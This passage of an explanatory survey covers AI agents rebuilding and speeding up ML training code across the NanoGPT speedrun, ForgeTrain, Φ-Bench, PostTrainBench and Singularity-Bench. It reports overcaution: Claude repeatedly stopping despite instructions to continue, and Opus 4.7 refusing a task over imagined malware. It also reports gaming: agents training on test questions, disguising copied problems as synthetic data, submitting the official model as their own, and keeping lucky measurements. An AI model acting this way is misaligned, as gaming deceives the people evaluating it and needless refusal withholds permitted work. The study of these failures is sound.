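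Training time alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent rebuilt a particular method. The researchers also compared the agents' code with the human code in two ways. First, they used a language model to turn each script into a vector and measured how far the agent's script had moved from the old record towards the new one. Second, they had DeepSeek-R1 estimate what fraction of the human changes o3-mini had made. Faster scripts tended to be more similar to the human ones, but the vector measure explained at most 27% of the variation in speed for any model and set of hints. Neither comparison can detect memorisation, since a memorised solution would look very similar to the human one.

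### Agents enter the contest

Agents have since worked on the speedrun itself, where nobody gives them a description of the next improvement. METR found four records, set between late 2025 and early 2026, that credit both an AI agent and a person. All four agents were built specially for machine-learning research. One of them, Station, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than a typical recent human record. Nobody disclosed how much the agents had cost to run, how many attempts had failed or how much the people had helped.

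Controlled experiments give a better idea of what agents can do alone. Intology, which built one of the four agents, ran Codex, Claude Code and a system called Autoresearch on its own benchmark, *NanoGPT-Bench*. With about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet access, the agents recovered 9.3% of the progress humans had made in five months. They spent most of their computing time tuning settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch reasoned more about changing the algorithm but usually did not implement the changes.

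In July 2026, METR (2026) compared agents with people by cost. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 would therefore speed up the code by about 3,000/2,500 = 1.2% on that budget.

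METR started six agents from the March 2026 record and spent up to about $10,000 on each. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress only because they had kept their luckiest measurements. When METR timed their final code again, it was no faster than the starting code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. The human cost is a rough estimate. METR says its agents ran experiments wastefully, but it does not expect a more efficient set-up to change the horizons much.

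### Two weeks of searching for a better optimiser

The largest public experiments use another track of the speedrun, in which contestants try to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. The model, data and batch size are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the initial weights and related settings. Running time does not count, so writing faster GPU code does not help.

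In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks in spring 2026. They completed about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, while the best human result at the time was 2,990.

The agents had help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress, but also to restart agents or stop them from breaking the rules or fixating on one method. The agents could also read the other contestants' submissions. Both final recipes contained Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variant of Muon. Claude found it only because it checked for new submissions after a restart.

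Claude repeatedly declared the search finished and waited for instructions, despite written instructions to continue, and lost about 22 hours this way in its first session. Codex hardly ever stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. It also ended some runs before the learning rate had come down, which made them hard to judge because much of the improvement in loss comes at the end. When trying a new optimiser, the agents did not always retune the learning rate first, so they may have rejected good methods that only needed a different setting.

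They also added components far more readily than they removed them. When Prime Intellect had Claude go through its final recipe removing components one by one and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps because some of the components had been making it worse.

### Eighteen models without the internet

In August, Prime Intellect published the larger experiment whose rules against lucky results were described earlier. The 18 models had no internet access, and each agent had eight H200 GPUs. They started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. Most models got at least three attempts, and Prime Intellect continued the most promising one after about a day. The last column of the table uses the same kind of fraction as the Meta benchmark, but with steps instead of minutes. For Claude Fable 5 it is (3,290 − 2,726)/(3,290 − 2,600),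 or 82%.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Days until then | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

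The running times differ a good deal, which favours the models that Prime Intellect chose to continue. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when every model had the same amount of time, number of experiments or number of output tokens.

Almost all the models thought of similar improvements, and their results differed mostly because of how they tested those ideas. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or after a crash they had caused themselves. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalisation because of a scaling error in its own implementation. With no reference code to compare against, the only sign of such an error is a disappointing loss, which a bad idea would also produce.

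The strongest models repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that no longer helped, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. One such return, late in the process, saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that had each hurt results on their own and found some that helped together.

Sound mathematical reasoning did not always improve training results. Kimi K3 noticed that its version of Muon left singular values between 0.68 and 1.13, so it searched for constants a, b and c that would bring them closer to 1. It found a set that put them all between 0.9991 and 1.0009. With these constants, the loss in a real training run was 0.002 higher than before. A difference that small could be partly seed noise, but the more exact calculation brought no visible benefit.

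### Recovering an idea and finding a new one

In Prime Intellect's August experiment, the agents had no hints like those in the Meta benchmark, so they had to choose, combine and tune methods themselves. This is harder than implementing a described idea, but the result can still consist entirely of known ideas. Prime Intellect concluded that no run had produced a fundamentally new method and that every successful component resembled something in the literature.

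One session of the spring experiment was a more direct test. Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so that the agents could not merely recombine papers and public submissions. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

GPT-5.5's results suggest that access to other people's ideas can matter a lot. It got down to 2,950 steps in spring, when it could read human submissions, but only to 3,234 in August without the internet. The two results are hard to compare, because in spring GPT-5.5 also had two weeks, more computing power and occasional human help, while its best August run lasted about a day under a somewhat stricter rule for accepting a record. Still, Prime Intellect had already concluded in spring that the agents needed new human records to keep improving. Fable 5 later did much better than the spring result without access to human submissions,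 though it may have learned some of the relevant methods in training.

A lack of new ideas is a less serious limitation than it sounds, because people also made most of their progress on the speedrun with known ideas. METR sorted the human and AI records up to March 2026 by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where inventions account for only about a seventh of the total gain. However, one of those inventions, Muon, had an influence far beyond the contest. Inventions also became more common once contestants had used up the obvious ideas to borrow, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

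It is hard to choose a starting point that tests fairly for new ideas. An agent that starts from an old record may know from training what came next. Starting from the newest record avoids that problem, but other agents may already have made the improvements that agents find easiest. METR adds that a company may have trained its models on this task, which would make their scores a poor guide to how well they do other research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, METR notes, has said whether it trains models on the task.

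### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic assesses its own models with a related task, in which the model gets working code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run faster. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Prime Intellect, the evaluation runs on CPUs instead of GPUs.

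The rise is large, and both models faced a similar assignment, so it is reasonable evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of optimisation. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and the size of a speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Human contestants made the NanoGPT speedrun about 31 times faster in 22 months, but they worked with different code, hardware and rules, so the figures don't show that Mythos Preview outperformed them.

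The task also leaves out much of what makes rebuilding difficult. An agent that starts with slow but correct code can check its results against that code after every change, but an agent that starts from a written description has no such code to compare with.

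## Rebuilding the software that trains large models

The speedrun trains a small model on a single machine. Developers of larger models usually rely on a training framework, a library that divides the work among many GPUs and keeps it running for weeks. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM is one of the best known. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megatron-LM's main directory contains 128,275 lines. An agent that rebuilds such software has to make it both fast and correct, which is difficult because many changes that speed up training can also introduce errors.

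### What a framework adds to a training script

A large model may not fit on one GPU. In a common setup, each parameter takes 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for AdamW's two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB before the GPU stores any intermediate results, but an H100 has 80 GB.

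Frameworks divide the work among GPUs in several ways. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and processes different sequences, and the GPUs then average their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives each GPU different layers. Developers combine these methods for very large models. In one speed test, NVIDIA used 1,024 GPUs to train 16 copies of a model with 314 billion parameters, dividing each copy's layers into eight stages and splitting its matrices eight ways.

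All this splitting means GPUs constantly exchange data. A framework hides much of the delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the GPU is still computing those of earlier ones. This creates a new kind of bug, in which the optimiser updates a weight before all its gradients have arrived.

Low-precision arithmetic also speeds up training but can introduce errors. GPUs calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but the usual 16-bit format, BF16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. If a weight is 1.0 and the optimiser adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1.0 and the update is lost. Frameworks therefore do most of the matrix arithmetic in 16 bits but keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimiser.

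Hardware failures also become routine when thousands of GPUs run for weeks. NVIDIA says Megatron-Core, the library on which Megatron-LM runs, includes automatic restarts, detection of failed or stalled machines, and fast checkpoints spread over many GPUs.

### Measuring speed with model FLOPs utilisation

Engineers usually judge a framework's speed by its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs:

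MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak operations per second per GPU).

For example, He and colleagues calculate that training MiniCPM4-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, takes 3.207 billion operations per token on sequences of 4,096 tokens. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 64 H100s together process 8 million tokens per second, they do 25.7 quadrillion useful operations per second out of a possible 63.3 quadrillion, so the MFU is 40.5%. At that speed, a run over a trillion tokens takes about 35 hours. Raising the MFU to 44.13% would shorten it to about 32 hours.

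No framework gets close to 100%. NVIDIA reports 42% to 50% for Megatron-Core on H100s. Some time goes to communication and some to steps that move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. When He and colleagues profiled MiniCPM4-0.5B, normalisation, activation functions, the optimiser and similar steps took 24% of the GPU's computing time but added almost nothing to the operation count.

MFU figures are comparable only if they are based on the same way of counting operations. A common shortcut of counting six operations per parameter per token omits the part of attention that compares positions with one another, which is 18.8% of the arithmetic in this model. A high MFU is also not evidence that the training is correct.

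### Φ-Bench: 85 tasks from real codebases

In September 2026, researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China, the company StepFun and other institutions released *Φ-Bench*, a benchmark of this kind of engineering (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 85 tasks, selected from 5,215 candidates, come from the code, change histories and research behind software for training and running language models. Agents work on one H20 GPU and can see the test cases but not the scoring code.

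The tasks have three formats. In 55 of them, the agent completes or speeds up one function in a single file. Another 20 are long implementation tasks that require changes across several files of a repository. In the last 10, the agent gets a whole system and a performance goal and must work out what to change.

In one of the single-function tasks, the agent must rebuild a function removed from the code for Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer that carries a state from each position in a sequence to the next. The function prepares the state update. Given a step size δ, an input u and model values A and B, it must return exp(δA), which scales the old state, and δBu, which adds the new input. The results must match the reference within a tolerance of 0.001, even for a sequence with only one position. The agent submits once and scores 1 or 0.

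The task's title mentions "ZOH discretization". ZOH stands for zero-order hold, a standard method, and its textbook formula for the second quantity is (exp(δA) − 1)Bu/A. With δ = 0.1, A = −1 and B = u = 1, the textbook formula gives 0.095, while the specification's formula gives 0.1. An agent that used the textbook formula would fail, so the specification has to state its own.

Speed tasks are graded more severely than the word "score" suggests. If s is the agent's performance relative to the starting code and r is the reference solution's, the reward is

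ln(s/r) / ln r, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

When the reference doubles the speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 0. The agent needs a speed-up of 2.8 times to score 0.5 and 4 times to score 1. An agent with an overall score of 36% may therefore have improved the code in more than 36% of cases.

Ding and colleagues tested eight models, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 36.53%. The table gives rounded scores for the top four models and the lowest-scoring one.

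| Model | Overall | Single functions | Long implementation | Whole-system optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 37.2% | 21.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 26.1% | 19.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.7% | 28.8% | 16.6% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.5% | 25.5% | 14.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.3% | 16.1% | 11.5% | 2.0% |

Every model did worse on long implementation than on single functions, which fits the earlier evidence that agents have more trouble making many parts work together than writing one part. The high scores for whole-system optimisation are harder to interpret, because agents could submit up to 16 versions and keep the best, whereas single-function tasks allowed only one. The reference solutions may also have been easier to beat. Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 on the 20 long tasks amounts to less than half a task.

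### How stronger agents ran their experiments

Ding and colleagues also compared the working records of three agents on one optimisation task. The agents had to improve a language model's predictions under a fixed computing budget by tuning how the model sends tokens to its specialised sub-networks. The measure was bits per byte, a form of validation loss in which lower is better.

Opus 5 built a short local version of the experiment, checked that its results agreed with the real measurement, and used it to discard weak ideas before submitting anything. In one test, a change to the learning-rate schedule worsened the result from 1.3646 to 1.3932. The two runs had the same seed and number of steps, so Opus 5 treated the difference as real. It inferred that training had spent too long at very low learning rates, switched to a schedule that keeps the rate high for longer, and reached 1.3248.

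In another case, a change seemed to slow training down. Opus 5 found that editing the code had forced PyTorch to recompile it. When it repeated the comparison without the extra compile time, the slowdown disappeared, so it kept the change.

The weaker agents learned less from each attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often changed several things at once, and it wasted one submission on a checkpoint that would not load. Qwen3.7-Max changed one thing at a time, but many of the differences it measured were no larger than the noise. The same habits separated strong from weak models in Prime Intellect's speedrun. However, Ding and colleagues' comparison covers one task, and they selected the agents knowing how well each had done, so it illustrates what may have caused the gap but does not prove it.

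### RSIBench-Infra: speeding up production systems

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gave agents larger systems that already worked. Its 20 tasks start from the official recipes for running or training particular models, on up to 32 GPUs or similar chips. Agents have eight hours and may change any part of the software. Only four tasks involve training.

The grader installs the agent's changes on a clean system and measures the speed of the complete job. In the training tasks, it also replays fixed inputs and compares the loss and gradient size at every step with the original's. One agent based on Qwen3.8-Max made supervised fine-tuning 1.25 times faster but scored zero because its submission failed this check.

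Of 130 results from seven agents, 86 (66.2%) were valid speed-ups of more than 10%. GPT-6 Astra achieved this on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.33 times. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on eight of the ten tasks that counted. Its other ten ended in errors from Anthropic's safety policy and were excluded. Wu and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so small differences in rank mean little.

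The success rate looks much better than the scores on *Φ-Bench* mainly because the standards differ. Here an agent has to beat an official recipe, which Wu and colleagues do not assume is the best possible, while on *Φ-Bench* it has to beat a solution that already improves on the starting code.

### ForgeTrain: a framework written by an agent loop

The most ambitious example is a complete pre-training framework released in May 2026 by OpenBMB, which publishes the MiniCPM models. OpenBMB said an agent wrote the framework end to end with "zero human edits". The project's README, *ForgeTrain* (2026), claims an MFU of 44.13% on 64 H100s, against about 40% for Megatron-LM, and describes MiniCPM4-0.5B as "fully pretrained" with the framework. A paper by He and colleagues, who include staff of Tsinghua University and ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, followed in September.

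The agent starts with an empty repository and a trusted framework to use as a reference. It reads the framework, writes code, launches a training job, checks the logs for the cause of any failure, and tries again until the code passes an automatic test called a gate. Because the agent can read the framework's code, the task is closer to the translation tasks of Feng and colleagues than to rebuilding from a specification.

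The gates change as the work proceeds. Before the agent writes any of the framework, it runs the reference and records its intermediate results. For MiniCPM4-0.5B, these include 183 arrays from the forward pass and 339 from the backward pass. The agent's code must reproduce them all exactly. This is stricter than the parity tests described earlier, because the code must even add numbers in the same order as the reference. An error therefore shows up at a particular array instead of as a slightly odd loss curve. The code that passed this stage on eight GPUs ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed.

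After that, the agent may change the order of calculations to gain speed. The gates now compare the loss and the size of the gradients with the reference over a real training run, and also require a higher MFU. According to the README, the loss had to stay within 1% of the reference in the long training test. This limit is loose, because at the speedrun's loss of 3.28 it would allow a difference of 0.033, about 25 times the seed noise there. The accepted changes for MiniCPM4-0.5B also include fixes for invalid values in the loss calculation and for a fault in the embedding's backward pass, so at least one bug had probably got past an earlier gate.

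People wrote none of the new framework's code, but they provided the reference, a description of the target model and hardware, and what the project calls the harness. This scaffold sets milestones, runs gates and keeps the agent from editing them. The agent filled in the details of the milestones and gates for each model, and these were then frozen. The harness also contains notes on which optimisations have worked before, and the new framework uses existing libraries such as PyTorch and NVIDIA's Transformer Engine.

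He and colleagues argue that the notes matter because some improvements slow the code at first. While the agent was rewriting the backward pass of attention, the time per call rose from 5.19 milliseconds to more than 6.3, then fell to 1.90 after the remaining changes. An agent that kept only changes with an immediate benefit would have stopped at 5.19 milliseconds.

Other tests removed some or all of the harness. With no harness, an agent working on a larger model sped up training by storing the optimiser's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which risks losing small updates. Another run kept the milestones but removed the rules on training quality. The agent in that run became too cautious. It kept trying to match the reference exactly and stayed near 37% MFU, compared with 46.1% with the full harness. Each test was a single run, but together they suggest that an agent needs to know how much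 numerical difference is acceptable.

### How well the evidence supports ForgeTrain's claims

The paper reports that the new code beat the established framework in all seven combinations of model and hardware it describes, by a relative 4.7% to 33.2%. Five of the comparisons used two chips and two used eight, so they barely test the problems of very large runs. Each version also includes only what one training job needs and supports one model on one type of hardware, whereas Megatron-LM supports many.

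The README's 44.13% for MiniCPM4-0.5B comes from a version with extra GPU routines that the agent wrote later. He and colleagues report 41.66% on 16 H100s for the version they used in the training run, compared with 40.3% for Megatron-LM, a relative gain of about 3%. That run covered only the decay phase, the last part of pre-training, when the learning rate falls. Both frameworks started it from the same checkpoint, so most of what the two models learned came from the same earlier training.

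The release page for MiniCPM5-1B, *MiniCPM5 1B Armv9 FlagOS*, attributes the model's pre-training to ForgeTrain, but the paper again documents only a decay phase from a shared checkpoint. ModelBest may have done fuller runs that the paper leaves out.

The results are consistent with correct code. For MiniCPM5-1B, the final losses after 48,000 steps were 1.3227 with the new framework and 1.3226 with the reference, and the average scores on eight benchmarks were 38.2 and 38.9. Only a much smaller model, with 130 million parameters, was trained all the way from the start of pre-training through fine-tuning. Its final loss was 0.845 with the new framework and 0.861 with the reference. There was only one run with each framework, so the new framework's advantage of almost 2% may be only seed noise.

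No independent team appears to have published a check of these results. Anyone with suitable GPUs can time the released code, but repeating the agent's work requires the harness, which the README listed as "coming soon".

### A demonstration compared with a benchmark

The 37% score on *Φ-Bench* is compatible with an agent having written ForgeTrain, a working framework, even though the benchmark's tasks are smaller, because the agents worked under different conditions. The ForgeTrain agent needed about ten hours to overtake Megatron-LM on MiniCPM4-0.5B and two or three more days to reach 41.66%, and it could check its work against exact intermediate results throughout. An agent on *Φ-Bench* gets at most 16 submissions and no credit for only matching the reference solution's speed.

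A demonstration can show that something is possible on a scale too large for most benchmarks to repeat. It is poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because the developers choose the project and can keep adjusting the harness until the agent succeeds. Seven successes are better evidence than one, but readers also need to know how many attempts failed. A benchmark fixes the tasks in advance and counts the failures, so it is better for comparing agents and estimating reliability. But its tasks have to be short enough to repeat and easy to grade, so it may miss what an agent can do in a week with a good harness.

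These limits are more serious when a demonstration has no reference to match. In October 2026, *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明* (杨, 2026) reported a claim by the start-up Mirendil that one researcher with AI agents had pre-trained a code model from an empty repository in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computing. Agents reportedly did more than 99% of the programming, experiments and debugging, while the researcher chose the direction, checked results and stepped in at important points. Even if this is all accurate, it doesn't show how much the outcome depended on the researcher's judgement. To find out, outsiders could choose several new models and machines, give the same harness to people with different levels of experience, and publish every attempt.

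## Building a pipeline to meet a goal instead of a specification

Some benchmarks have no reference implementation. The agent gets an objective, some data and a budget, and may build any pipeline. The objective is usually a score for the trained model, such as the lowest possible loss on text that the agent never sees.

Setting a goal leaves room for better designs than the published one. An agent that knows a stronger optimiser than the original researchers used can earn a higher score with it, whereas in a rebuilding test the same choice would count as a departure from the specification. Grading is also simpler, because nobody has to write a rubric or decide how close two losses should be.

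The drawback is that the score no longer measures whether an agent can follow a description. A correct copy of an old recipe may score lower than a buggy version of a newer one. In *Singularity-Bench*, for example, one agent's text-generation code stored its intermediate results but never read them back, so the model wrote every token after the first without seeing the earlier text. The score depended only on the model's loss, which separate code calculated, and the benchmark's developers accepted the score after a manual review. Comparing the generated text with a reference implementation's output would have exposed the bug. A low score is also harder to explain, since the agent may have chosen a poor method, implemented a good one incorrectly or run out of time.

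### Ten hours of post-training

A base language model has learned to continue text but not to answer questions as an assistant would. *PostTrainBench* tests how well agents can supply that training. Its 28 tasks pair each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and health advice. In each task, the agent tries to raise the model's score on the benchmark and can search the web for data and methods.

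The overall score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer post-trained. Official post-training adds 83.5 percentage points on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and 27.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. One point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL.

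In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25%, the base models scored 8.5%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without training the models, raised the overall score to 18.1%, about five points below the best agent.

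In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The agent found a collection of coding examples, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. It then supplied a missing configuration file, trained again on 30,000 examples, and finished with a score of 37.3%, up from zero.

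Agents beat the official versions on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had far more computing power but wanted a general-purpose model, while the agent trained the model for a single test. Every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method, and only Claude models added a stage of reinforcement learning.

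Scores have risen since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, lists separate results for three of the four base models. On Qwen3-4B, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. A result for one base model isn't directly comparable with an average over four, but the gap looks much smaller than it did in March. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several scaffolds that raise scores on this benchmark, for instance by organising the search for training data, so some later gains may come from the scaffold rather than the model.

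The rules forbid training on the test questions, but some agents did. A language model audited the runs and flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of those flags in its 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test set directly. Others copied test questions into data they labelled synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in the copied problems but kept their logic. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model instead of its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data, then did so hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context. A flagged run gets the base model's score, so cheating raised the published averages only where the auditor missed it.

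### Seven short tasks on one GPU

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter tasks from a wider range of fields. Agents train models to predict the next character of Shakespeare, classify images and news articles, label the pixels of photographs, forecast the temperature of electrical transformers, and make predictions about molecules and forests. Each task comes with a simple training script and a locked evaluation script. Agents have 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 GPU, without internet access. Only the pixel-labelling task allows pretrained weights. Seven agents each did every task five times in April 2026, for a total of 245 runs.

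The overall score is the average relative improvement over the supplied script. On the Shakespeare task, Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the loss from 3.438 to 2.086 on average, an improvement of 39%. Across all seven tasks it averaged 30.2%, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29.3%) and GPT-5.5 (28.7%). Qwen3.6-Plus came last at 18.8%. Most of the supplied scripts make only five passes over the data, so agents could probably get part of these gains by training longer.

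Agents that launched more training scripts tended to score lower. In one run on the molecule task, Qwen3.6-Plus launched 36 scripts that all ended up with the same basic architecture. Opus 4.7 launched far fewer but tried several designs.

Only six runs produced no valid score. In three of them, Claude models used a PyTorch feature that adds a prefix to every parameter's name, so the locked script could not load the saved checkpoint, although the trained models worked. In another, Opus 4.7 refused to do the task, as it had in earlier trials when it mistook the supplied files for possible malware. The last two runs failed because of ordinary coding errors by Qwen3.6-Plus.

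Kampa and colleagues checked logs and files afterwards and would have disqualified any run that broke the rules. Since all six missing scores have other causes, the audit apparently disqualified none of the 245 runs. However, four tasks are scored on validation data that agents can also use while they work, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the one that does best on that data will get a somewhat inflated score without breaking any rule.

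### Singularity-Bench: six stages of building an AI agent

*Singularity-Bench*, published in November 2026, sets much larger tasks, which cover six stages in developing an AI agent. For each stage, the developers ran an established human-built system on the same hardware. The agents being tested have no internet access. The second stage, mid-training, continues pre-training on more carefully selected data.

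| Stage | Starting code | Time and GPUs | Human-built baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-train a language model | nanoGPT, a short public codebase for GPT-2-style models | 12 hours, 4 GB300s | OLMo 2 recipe in Megatron-LM |
| Mid-train a model before a fixed reinforcement-learning stage | Megatron-LM, without a checkpoint converter | 12 hours, 4 GB300s | PRISM data mixture in Megatron-LM |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | A minimal reinforcement-learning framework | 12 hours, 4 GB300s | Miles, a reinforcement-learning framework |
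| Serve a model with 320 billion parameters | A slow reference server | 12 hours, 4 GB300s | SGLang |
| Write a scaffold for coding agents | Python's standard library | 6 hours, 1 GB300 | Claude Code |
| Run 28 models on a shared cluster | A naive scheduling policy | 4 hours, 16 GB300s | NVIDIA Dynamo |

The benchmark's overall score, the Singularity-Index, is

I = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / 6,

where each r is the agent's score divided by the human baseline's. For pre-training, where a lower score is better, the ratio is the other way up. A failed task counts as zero, and there is no upper limit on r, so an exceptional result on one task can make up for weak results elsewhere.

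Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had an index of 1.25 and was the only one of 11 agents above 1. The table shows its results alongside those of the next two agents, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

| Task and measure | Human baseline | Opus 5.5 | Ratio for Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: perplexity (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 | 13.33 | 12.89 |
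| Mid-training: accuracy after the fixed stage | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 0.201 |
| Reinforcement learning: share of tasks solved | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 | 0.530 | 0.517 |
| Serving: simulated dollars per GPU-hour | 8.18 | 11.52 | 1.41 | 9.70 | 1.47 |
| Scaffold: average task score | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 | 0.309 | 0.322 |
| Cluster: speed and completeness of service | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 | 0.392 | 0.318 |
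| Singularity-Index | 1.00 | 1.25 | | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The other ten agents averaged 0.60. Some of the difference comes from failed tasks. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on serving, mostly because their servers crashed, ran out of memory or responded too slowly. The scaffold also mattered, as GLM 5.3 had an index of 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex.

More than half of Opus 5.5's lead over the human baselines comes from mid-training. Without that task, its average ratio would be 1.14. Each mid-trained model goes through the same five hours of reinforcement learning and is then tested on mathematics, programming and science. The developers found that this stage mostly taught models to answer in the expected format. Opus 5.5 had already trained its model on complete worked solutions in that format, and to finish within the length limit. For PRISM, the human baseline, 52.5% of the training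 tokens were raw web text and code. The ratio of 1.82 therefore partly reflects how well Opus 5.5 prepared its model for this particular kind of test.

### Designing a language model in 12 hours

The pre-training agents receive about eight million web documents, already converted into tokens, and choose everything else about the model and its training. The score is the model's perplexity on 4,007 private documents. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 12.77 corresponds to a loss of 2.55, and the baseline's 14.17 corresponds to 2.65.

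The main design problem is how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. By the usual shortcut of six operations per parameter per token, training takes

C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the same C, a model with 30% fewer parameters can train on about 43% more tokens. Real figures differ somewhat, partly because a GPU does not run every model equally efficiently.

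The quality of an agent's model depended most on how much computation the agent got out of the hardware. The five best models were the five trained with the most computation. The supplied version of Triton, which compiles code for GPUs, did not support the GB300. Five agents patched it and reached 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each GPU, while the five that ran uncompiled code reached only 307 to 513. The eleventh agent, MiniMax M3 in Codex, produced no model because a malformed command ended its session after 53 minutes, before it saved a checkpoint.

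Opus 5.5 measured training speed before choosing the size of its model, and began its main run after 44 minutes. It trained a model with 0.68 billion parameters, not counting the embedding and output layers, on 21.6 billion tokens. Opus 5 used almost the same amount of computation to train a larger model, with 0.97 billion such parameters, on 16.6 billion tokens, and did slightly worse. Both used Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun. Opus 5.5 set the learning rate according to elapsed time, so that it fell steadily to zero over the last 40% of training.

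GPT-6.1 Sol's model was trained with about 18% more computation than Opus 5.5's but had a worse perplexity, 13.33. The developers suggest three possible reasons: GPT-6.1 Sol used AdamW, stopped lowering the learning rate at 5% of its peak, and fixed the model's size before running any speed tests. Nobody changed these choices one at a time, so we don't know how much each mattered.

### Building a reinforcement-learning system

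In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent must make GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, a better coding agent. The model attempts a programming task by issuing commands in a sandbox, a fixed test checks whether it succeeded, and the training code adjusts the model based on the result. The benchmark supplies the sandbox, 655 training tasks and their tests. The agent must write the system that runs many attempts at once, trains the model on them and sends the new weights to the GPUs that generate the next attempts. The agent may not fine-tune the model on correct solutions or use another model's answers.

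The final score is the average of the success rates on 73 tasks similar to the training tasks and 100 from SWE-bench Verified. The untrained model scored 0.384. Miles raised this to 0.539 and Opus 5.5 to 0.533.

Opus 5.5 used three GPUs to generate attempts and one for training, so neither job had to wait for the other. It trained only about 1.5 billion of the model's parameters, so it could send the updated weights to the other GPUs in about 0.8 seconds. GRPO, the training method it used, provides no training signal from a task when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Opus 5.5 therefore began with four attempts per task and added four more only if the results were mixed.

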